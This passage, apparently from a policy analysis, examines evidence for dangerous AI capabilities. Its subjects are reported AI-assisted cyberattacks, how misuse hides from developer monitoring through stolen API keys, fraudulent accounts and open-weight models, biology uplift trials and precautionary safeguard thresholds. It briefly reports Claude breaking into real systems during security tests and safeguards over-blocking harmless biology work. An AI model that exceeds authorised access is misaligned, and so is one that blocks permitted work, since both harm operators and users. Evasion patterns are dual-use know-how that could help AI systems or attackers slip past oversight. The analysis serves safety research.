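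The two accounts are not fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, and Anthropic supported its attribution by noting that it was consistent with public reporting. Microsoft based part of its own evidence of AI use on the style of the comments in one program, which suggested only that the author "might have" used AI. But Microsoft could observe the attacks, which Anthropic could see only partly, so Microsoft's report is good evidence that the campaign was real. Nobody offered comparable evidence for the 2025 espionage campaign.

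Without a developer's records, it is much harder to work out what the AI did. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an attack on an unnamed internet provider. The attacker was reading subscribers' records about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool built for authorised security testing, because the hacked machines had been communicating with a server that ran it. But Microsoft could not tell how the attacker and the AI had divided the work, and victims will usually know even less than Microsoft did.

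Other investigators learned more because the attackers were careless. The security firm CrowdStrike could study four hacking groups because all four had left their servers open to the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. The groups had used Claude and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two of them showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets, which is some of the better outside evidence of uplift. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year, according to Geller's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026).

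VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* is also based on data from an exposed server. It documents 66 AI-driven operations that one operator ran in sixteen days. Acronis' *BOSSAI* (2026) describes another lone operator, who used a system of 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) analyses prompts that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers. These records are valuable because they do not come from an AI developer, but they probably overrepresent attackers who are bad at hiding.

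Daniel Miessler, a security writer, has tried to count all such cases in a public list, *AI Hacking Incidents*, which he introduced in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). The list had 289 entries by 17 November 2026. Early entries include confirmed use of OpenAI's ChatGPT by five state-linked groups in February 2024 and of Google's Gemini by an Iranian group in January 2025. In all of these, the AI only assisted a person.

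| Year | Reported incidents | AI carried out some of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The list counts published reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater interest in the subject. It grades 146 of the 289 incidents as confirmed, but a statement by the model's developer can be enough for that grade. Only 57 incidents had two or more independent publishers. The reports named a model in only 119 cases, so most reports can't show that any particular model had reached a capability threshold.

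### From release to publication

Some of the reports give enough dates to estimate how long a case takes to become public.

| Case | First known AI misuse | Detection | Publication | Misuse to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 (extortion) | Probably spring 2025 | June or July 2025 | August 2025 | Probably over 3 months |
| GTG-1002 (espionage) | September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | About 2 months |
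| GTG-20006 (Russian espionage) | February 2026 | Not published | 31 July (Microsoft), 10 September 2026 (Anthropic) | 5 to 7 months |
| GTG-50029 (hacktivist) | Spring 2026 | Not published | 10 September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CrowdStrike's four groups | May 2026 | Not published | October 2026 | About 5 months |
| GTG-10007 and GTG-50014 | Not published | By August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Unknown |

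The February date comes from Microsoft and applies here only if Microsoft and Anthropic were tracking the same people. For the cases in the last row, Anthropic gave only the period its report covers, so publication could have come anywhere from ten days to nine months after disruption.

The time between a model's release and its misuse is harder to estimate, because Anthropic did not name the exact models. The newest model GTG-1002 could have used, Opus 4.1, came out about three months before the public learned of the campaign. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month Microsoft first saw the Russian group using AI. Microsoft published its report more than five months later. If the attackers used older models, the delays were longer.

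A developer can detect misuse well before publishing it, as happened with the 2025 espionage campaign. The developer may have decent reasons to wait, such as finishing the investigation and warning victims. But anyone who relies on published cases, including most legislators, will see the evidence months after the developer does.

They may also never receive it. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that Anthropic had not published overall figures on how much misuse it detects. Martin also quoted David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. Agranovich said the public knew about these cases only because Anthropic had investigated them, and warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it. A developer that looks for misuse and reports it can easily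 seem to have a more dangerous product than one that does neither.

### Who can see misuse

What a developer can see depends on how the attacker reaches the model.

| The attacker uses | What the developer can see | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Their own account | The requests and the account details | Victims, who see the break-in but usually not the AI |
| A stolen account or key | The requests, under someone else's name | The real owner |
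| A reseller | The requests, mixed with those of other customers | The reseller |
| A downloaded model | Nothing | Victims, or anyone who finds the attacker's server |

Attackers commonly use stolen access. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys, the credentials that identify a program to Anthropic's service, and mixed malicious requests with the real owners' traffic. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

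False accounts can hide a lot of activity too. The Next Web reported that Anthropic accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would not look suspicious in any one account. According to Anthropic, Moonshot presented Claude's answers to its customers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Another group, GTG-50021, sold access to a different model under the name "Claude". Attackers may therefore be wrong about which model they are using, and investigators who rely on the attackers' notes will repeat the mistake.

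Developers can't monitor how people use open-weight models, because anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. Developers also can't ban users or withdraw the models, and users can remove the safeguards. Even when a developer monitors a model, a ban may come too late to stop a system that someone has already built with it. The Next Web described a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform that ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

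Attackers use open models. In *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, Poireault (2026) reported on an attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. It is hard to tell how much of that increase AI caused. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argued that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

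Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, which weakens the usual reassurance that they are less capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap by matching each open model to a closed model with similar results and comparing their release dates. The strongest open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

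AISI considered the result from the simulated attacks less reliable because it had fewer of them. It also thought its testing had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at one simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

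Open models lag behind closed ones by about as long as misuse takes to become public. When Anthropic published its report in September 2026, people had been able to download a model roughly as good as Opus 4.6 at narrow cyber tasks for about three months. Cases can therefore be published too late to affect who has the capability, even if they are in time to improve the safeguards on closed models. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match jumps as large as those it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

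### No reported attacks with the strongest models

The cyber cases in Anthropic's September report all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the stronger Fable, which is available to the general public, or Mythos, which is available only to selected organisations. The only case in the report that did was one of distillation, in which someone covertly used a model's answers to train a rival.

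By April 2026, Anthropic had established that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days. By the end of August, it had reported no attacks that used a model of this class. Testing, rather than reported misuse, therefore provided the first proof of this capability in Anthropic's strongest models, contrary to the argument that misuse provides the first conclusive evidence.

Restricted access is probably the main reason there were no attacks with Mythos, since criminals were certainly interested. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group tried more than a dozen approaches to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but failed.

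This cannot explain the absence of attacks with Fable, which anyone could use. But Fable was on general release for less than three of the nine months that the September report covers, since on 3 June 2026 Guru and colleagues still described Anthropic's most capable model as not yet available to the wider public. The report describes five groups that used other Claude models to attack organisations. If Fable had attracted such groups at the same rate as all the other models combined, Anthropic would have expected about 5 × 3/9 = 1.7 cases in three months. Assuming that cases arise independently, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.7), or about 18%, so the absence of cases does not show that something was keeping attackers away.

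Anthropic also said its cyber investigations had found "no malicious activity" on Fable or Mythos, which seems to be a broader claim. If it includes minor misuse, the models' short exposure to users is a poor explanation for finding none. The earlier study found 832 accounts, about 70 a month. Some users like these would presumably have tried Fable, and perhaps the safeguards stopped them.

Anthropic credited the safeguards, which it said greatly reduced the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. A change in November may provide a rough test. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that the new Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. That would mean most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless. If Anthropic is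 wrong, more attackers should get through, but the public might not hear about them until well into 2027.

Anthropic may also have missed some cases. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 records and found three, but overlooked a fourth from January 2026, which it discovered only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. These incidents occurred in Anthropic's own tests, with no malicious user trying to hide, so misuse by a careful attacker with a stolen account would presumably be harder to find.

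Finally, attackers may not have needed Fable. Anthropic wrote that none of the operations it described depended on an entirely new technique, and the older models were evidently good enough for attackers to break into dozens of organisations.

The evidence does not show which of these explanations matters most for Fable, but under any of them, the absence of reported attacks is a poor guide to what the models can do. In August 2026, someone who accepted only observed misuse as proof would have had to call Mythos Preview's hacking ability unproven, months after its users had begun repairing the flaws it found.

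## Biological weapons, where waiting for misuse fails

Searching for zero-days tests a model's hacking ability directly and safely, but biology has no equivalent test. Testing directly whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would require having someone try to make one with its help. The Biological Weapons Convention bans this, and an accident could cause the kind of outbreak the developer was worried about. Developers therefore test models on written plans, isolated parts of the work or harmless substitutes, and someone has to judge what a good result would mean for a real weapon.

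Waiting for a real attack would also allow far more harm. The criminal in the 2025 extortion case did serious damage, but Anthropic could close the account and the victims could rebuild their systems. A successful attack with a contagious disease could kill a great many people, and closing an account would not stop the disease from spreading.

A biological attack might not clearly prove that an AI model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic noted that a deliberate release of one naturally circulating virus would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. Investigators who did recognise an attack would still have to work out whether the attackers had used a model, which one, and whether they had needed it.

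### Five research projects

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways the company believed could help develop biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published evidence of this kind before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

| What the scientists used Claude for | Possible benefit | Possible danger | What the safeguards did |
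|---|---|---|---|
| A grant application to alter a virus, and later the editing of research documents | Better vaccines and treatments | A more harmful virus | Blocked the application but not the editing |
| Planning experiments on an animal virus and analysing data | Earlier warning of dangerous natural strains | A strain that could cause a pandemic | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
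| A complete grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity | Weakened viruses | Strengthened viruses | Allowed it |
| A database of venom molecules and software to optimise them | New painkillers | Incapacitating agents | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer and writing progress reports | New medicines | New toxic agents | Mostly allowed it |

The first case involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of them had links to military institutions, and the work in the grant application was planned for a military institution. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

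In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical, since the models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, could not do expert-level biology. In the third case, a customer of another reseller had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour.

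Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that scientists linked to such states routinely evade its controls to get help with research with both peaceful and military uses. But it did not take the five cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

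### Why the cases are hard to interpret

Biologists call research dual-use when the same knowledge could help or harm people. A study of how a virus becomes more dangerous might lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and requests to Claude for help with either might look identical. Even the scientists may not know which they are working on. Anthropic gave the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

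Scientists in these countries have to get around the regional block to use Claude for any work, so evading Anthropic's controls is less suspicious than it looks. The researcher in the fifth case also told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports. That is more worrying, though a scientist might also do it to keep a discovery from competitors.

Suppose that one in 100 projects like these serves a weapons programme, and that researchers ask for vague descriptions in 60% of the weapons projects and 10% of the others. The request then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability of a weapons project from 1% to only about 6%. If the researchers do not know the real purpose of their work, as in Biopreparat, they will behave much like other scientists. The ratio will then be close to 1, and the request will give Anthropic almost no evidence of a weapons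 project.

None of the five cases is therefore a clear example of observed malicious use, and they aren't strong evidence of capability either. The third shows that Opus 5 can quickly write a grant application, not that it can help someone make a weapon. This seriously weakens premise 2, that observed malicious use is unambiguous. Intent is usually clear when someone breaks into a hospital's network and demands money, but when intent is hidden, a record of real use can be as ambiguous as a test result.

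Some cases would be clearer, such as a user saying outright that they wanted to kill people and asking for help. But Anthropic considers open malice a sign that someone is not very sophisticated, so the clearest cases will tend to involve the people least likely to succeed.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for all of this. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quoted an X user who complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeated it uncritically. The complaint has more force here than in the cyber cases. Microsoft could observe the Russian hacking campaign independently, but the biological cases have no known victims, and nobody can ask an unnamed laboratory what it was doing.

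Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold the names, since identifying the scientists could endanger them. Its conclusions were also modest, so exaggeration seems less of a worry than with the 80 to 90% figure. Still, Anthropic chose which cases to publish and used them to argue that developers should offer their best biological capabilities only to vetted users. Someone who doubts that policy cannot check whether the cases support it.

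The same ambiguity makes it hard to design safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the safeguards were stopping too much harmless work. Fable 5 still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. By November, Anthropic was relying partly on checking who the user was. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a programme through which biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions than Fable.

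### What Anthropic concluded from its tests

If real use is this hard to interpret, tests must provide most of the evidence. By 2026, the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds still covered known chemical and biological weapons, in much the same words. The higher covered novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

| Model | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
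|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | "Hard to be confident" either way | Not passed |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Treated as passed | Not passed, but "much less clear" than before |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Treated as passed | Not passed |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Treated as passed | Not passed, under a reworded threshold |

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether any model passed the threshold for known weapons. In expert red-teaming, more than a dozen specialists scored the model's uplift from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. This just met the level that Anthropic had decided beforehand would be a meaningful signal for the lower threshold.

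Anthropic also asked biologists with PhDs to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and the model working alone averaged 4.0 over five attempts. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The biologists therefore seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, and neither came close to a working protocol.

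In these small trials, ten people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, while ten using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model was probably not worse at biology, because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, and chance can easily produce a difference of this size between groups of ten. Anthropic also emphasised that even someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the difficult laboratory work.

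Anthropic was more confident that Mythos Preview had not passed the threshold for novel weapons, because the model was poor at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights that only a world-leading specialist could provide. However, the threshold at the time referred to "significantly" helping teams backed by experts. Anthropic admitted that many models already met a very literal reading of this, simply by making such teams more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording.

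Two months later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the wording of the April threshold, yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold among its policy changes. Under the version in the Mythos 5.1 card, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. This is clearer than "significantly help", and Anthropic had announced in advance that it intended to change the threshold. But the new threshold is also harder to reach, and the change came just as the models were getting close to the old one.

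Anthropic was also unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had the capability for known biological weapons. In the card's summary, the company judged that it did, but later in the card it wrote that this was "difficult to say with full confidence" and that the results supported the view that the model "may" have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had conservatively treated earlier models as having the capability, and Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than they were. The summary therefore makes a precautionary decision look like rule-in evidence.

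In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that the judgement on novel weapons depended mostly on panels of perhaps fewer than ten experts in all, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Two of the three considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 for uplift. A panel that small gives little evidence about who was right. Automated tests have problems too. Anthropic plans to drop one that asks models to design genetic material, because designs that wouldn't work in reality can pass and some valid ones may fail.

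One of the more promising tests for Mythos 5.1 used a defensive task, so nobody had to design a weapon. Five teams, each including a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. This suggests that the model might be able to stand in for scarce experts, but the test had only five teams, and the specialists noticed a technical problem that the model had missed.

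### The laboratory trial

The 153-participant trial mentioned at the beginning is the largest published trial with real laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran it for eight weeks from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. The participants had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned each of them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off.

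Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
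| Estimated success on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows no sign of uplift, but its interval is so wide that the AI models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues chose the statistical model behind the second row after seeing the data. It combines results from all five tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at least a little. People with the AI models also got further through almost every stage of the work, though they were no more likely to finish.

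The trial found so little partly because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. According to Hong and colleagues, the survey's forecasts were 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

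The result is a reason not to rely on written tests. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). In the laboratory, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), cited in the review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), found that novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. That study had 57 participants and included no laboratory work.

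Many people attributed the difference to tacit knowledge, the practical skill acquired by doing the work. That may be only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%.

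The models had often given bad advice on a step that required no manual skill. If better advice had led all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about what current models can do.

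There is also some evidence of greater success in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that the institute's internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". That is worrying, but their success doesn't by itself show that AI helped them, since five people in the Active Site trial succeeded with only the internet.

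### Could a trial prove the capability?

More recent trials have mostly avoided laboratory work. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on which biological requests models refuse, calls uplift studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". Stopping at written plans makes a trial easier to run but increases the risk of misreading its results.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, its new model, or Kimi K3, a rival's model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. That conclusion does not follow, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect, and comparing two models can't show whether both help more than the internet does. Reflection was only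 beginning to run laboratory trials.

Amazon's much more careful study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), defined in advance who counted as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan had to cover, and how much improvement would count as material. Experts then graded plans without knowing whether the writer had used the model. They rated some plans for every type of weapon as comparable to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They did so before the model's release, which shows that a trial can detect uplift without anyone attempting an attack. The study tested only planning, though, not whether anyone could carry out the plans.

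If the Active Site laboratory trial had produced the success rates its designers planned for, it would have been strong evidence that the models made novices about twice as likely to complete difficult work. It would not have proved that a novice could make a weapon. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine the tasks into a single process. The participants also worked with a harmless virus and did nothing resembling an attack. However, they could not ask anyone for help or study outside their four-hour sessions, while a determined attacker could do both.

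Despite these gaps, a trial of the laboratory work alone could measure uplift, as long as the harmless virus was a fair substitute and the other stages were not impossible. For example, if an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of carrying out the attack, the overall chance is 1 in 2,000. A model that triples the chance of completing the laboratory work also triples the overall chance, to 3 in 2,000. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is whether a model "significantly" helps, so a large trial with a clear effect could reasonably count as rule-in evidence for it.

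The threshold for novel weapons is harder to test. Very few people have the expertise that a model would need to replace, so testers can't assemble a large comparison group, and nobody could safely check that a new weapon worked. Defensive exercises like the one with the crop disease are probably the closest testers can get to a direct test.

Even for known weapons, the evidence is likely to come late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have to hold one back for much of a year to get such a result before release. The argument in premises is therefore right that the best proof in biology may well come after release. But nobody has to wait for an attack to get that proof, because it can come from volunteers working with a harmless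 virus in a supervised laboratory.

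## Setting thresholds when proof may come late

The best evidence about a model may arrive after its release, as it did with the laboratory trial, but the developer has to choose safeguards beforehand. The developer could add safeguards only when evidence shows that the model has a dangerous capability, or whenever it cannot rule one out. It could also judge the overall risk without a fixed threshold, or release the model in stages and tighten the safeguards as reports of misuse come in. Developers have tried some version of each approach, and a regulator could require any of them.

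### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to interpret. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The report doesn't recommend one mistake over the other. It considers only evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the zero-days that Mythos Preview and Astra found. Those results made the dilemma much milder for hacking.

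*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the first edition, which warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary" but that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if abilities jumped suddenly. The California report adds that careful policy can speed up the science. For example, a rule that makes developers publish test results does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and it gives regulators better evidence for their next decision.

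Critics mostly worry about restrictions, especially on open models. Yann LeCun raised this concern when he attacked the 2025 espionage report. Another concern is that a laboratory result may be weak evidence of actual harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a new ability may not help attackers more than defenders, because practical barriers matter as well as technical potential.

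The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's safety policy explained the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which contains one of the more detailed warnings about overreach. The essay argues that burdensome measures with modest benefits take safety staff away from more useful work, tempt people to satisfy the letter of a rule, and can turn people against safety measures in general.

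*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that older high-risk industries learned gradually from their accidents. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no opportunity to learn from them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise argues that being caught unprepared is much worse than building testing facilities too soon. That is probably right about testing facilities, which are fairly cheap, but less obviously right about keeping a useful model from millions of people.

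The two sides therefore disagree largely about the size of two costs, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on them.

### When acting first pays

Suppose that a model with some dangerous capability would cause 10 units of harm a month, and that the developer would need 4 months to detect the misuse and stop it. Waiting then risks 40 units of harm. Suppose also that adding safeguards early would cause a one-off 6 units of harm, mainly by delaying work and inconveniencing legitimate users, and that the safeguards work perfectly.

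A developer that acts first pays 6 units whether or not the model is dangerous. A developer that waits loses 40 units if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the model has the capability, the expected loss from waiting is 40*p*, and acting first is cheaper when 40*p* is greater than 6, or when *p* is above 15%. More generally:

break-even probability = cost of acting early / (harm per month × months of delay × share of harm prevented)

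| Case | Harm at risk | Share prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40 | 100% | 15% |
| Detection takes 8 months | 80 | 100% | 7.5% |
| Irreversible release, with harm for 3 years | 360 | 100% | 1.7% |
| Harm 100 times greater | 4,000 | 100% | 0.15% |
| Safeguards stop half the harm | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| Safeguards stop a quarter of the harm | 40 | 25% | 60% |
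| Harm 100 times greater, safeguards stop a quarter | 4,000 | 25% | 0.6% |

A longer delay lowers the break-even probability only if the cost of acting early is mostly a one-off. If safeguards cost 1.5 units every month, a longer delay raises both sides of the comparison in the same proportion, and the break-even probability stays at 15%. Real safeguards have both kinds of cost. The delay is longer for a regulator that relies on published cases than for the developer.

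Irreversibility matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. But the precaution for such a model may be to keep it closed, and the loss of a useful tool for researchers and small companies could far exceed 6 units. If that loss were 60 units, the break-even probability would be 60 / 360, or about 17%, close to its original value.

Safeguards that only partly work raise the break-even probability. In the starting example, safeguards that stopped less than 15% of the harm would not be worth adding early even if the model were certainly dangerous, because their 6-unit burden would exceed the harm they prevented. If the harm were far larger, safeguards that stopped only a small share of it would be worth adding early even if the model were unlikely to be dangerous.

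By the same formula, a developer that waits for conclusive proof, say 95% certainty, is acting as if early safeguards cost 38 units to prevent 40 units of harm. That may be true of some restrictions, but it would be strange to assume it of all of them.

It also shows why ambiguous tests are useful. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, acting without testing means a loss of 6 units, and waiting means an average loss of 8. A developer could instead use the test described at the beginning, which is right 90% of the time, and add safeguards only after a positive result. It would then add safeguards 26% of the time, for an average loss of 1.56 units, and miss a dangerous model 2% of the time, for an average loss of 0.8. The total is about 2.4 units, so the test is worth up to 3.6 units, even though a positive result leaves the developer only 69% sure that the model is dangerous.

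Nobody knows the real values, and estimates of the harm from biological weapons may differ by a factor of a thousand. But the calculation shows that proof of danger is usually the wrong test for adding a safeguard.

### Waiting for rule-in evidence

For one capability, the automation of AI research, Anthropic has replaced the precautionary trigger in its 2025 policy with a rule of this kind. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the threshold is met if the company determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed or will do so, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic has to reach a positive finding, and part of the evidence may be an effect that has already happened.

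Such a rule is appealing because it restricts only the models that deserve it and gives weight to a company's announced findings. It can apply before a model is released. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing security policy mainly on demonstrated capabilities, and argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is concerning "when it exists, not when it is commercially available".

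This rule works reasonably well for hacking, because a developer can test for it directly. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to go from being unable to rule out a Critical rating for Astra to confirming one. The rule works badly for biology. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, so a developer following the rule would have to wait longest in the cases that worry it most.

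Developers should pay for faster and better tests, but money doesn't always produce an answer. The employee's essay says that in February 2026, nine months after releasing Opus 4 and despite a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the model's biological risk was high. In September, 16 months after the release, the company was still hedging about Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had insisted on rule-in evidence, it would have sold a series of increasingly capable models without the stricter protections.

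### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

The safeguards on Opus 4 are the best-known result of a precautionary trigger, although Anthropic began preparing them before it had results for that model. It had judged the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the lower weapons threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some biology tests, and after launching it Anthropic decided to give its next frontier model stricter protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. The company wanted the protections ready before its policy required them and expected to need practice in running them.

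Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed ASL-3 protections. Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and kept the ordinary protections.

The new protections included separate AI models that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. Anthropic expected to block some legitimate requests by mistake and to spend moderately more on computing. It also expected the protections to be imperfect. Outside researchers it paid to look for weaknesses had already found a few, which it said it could fix.

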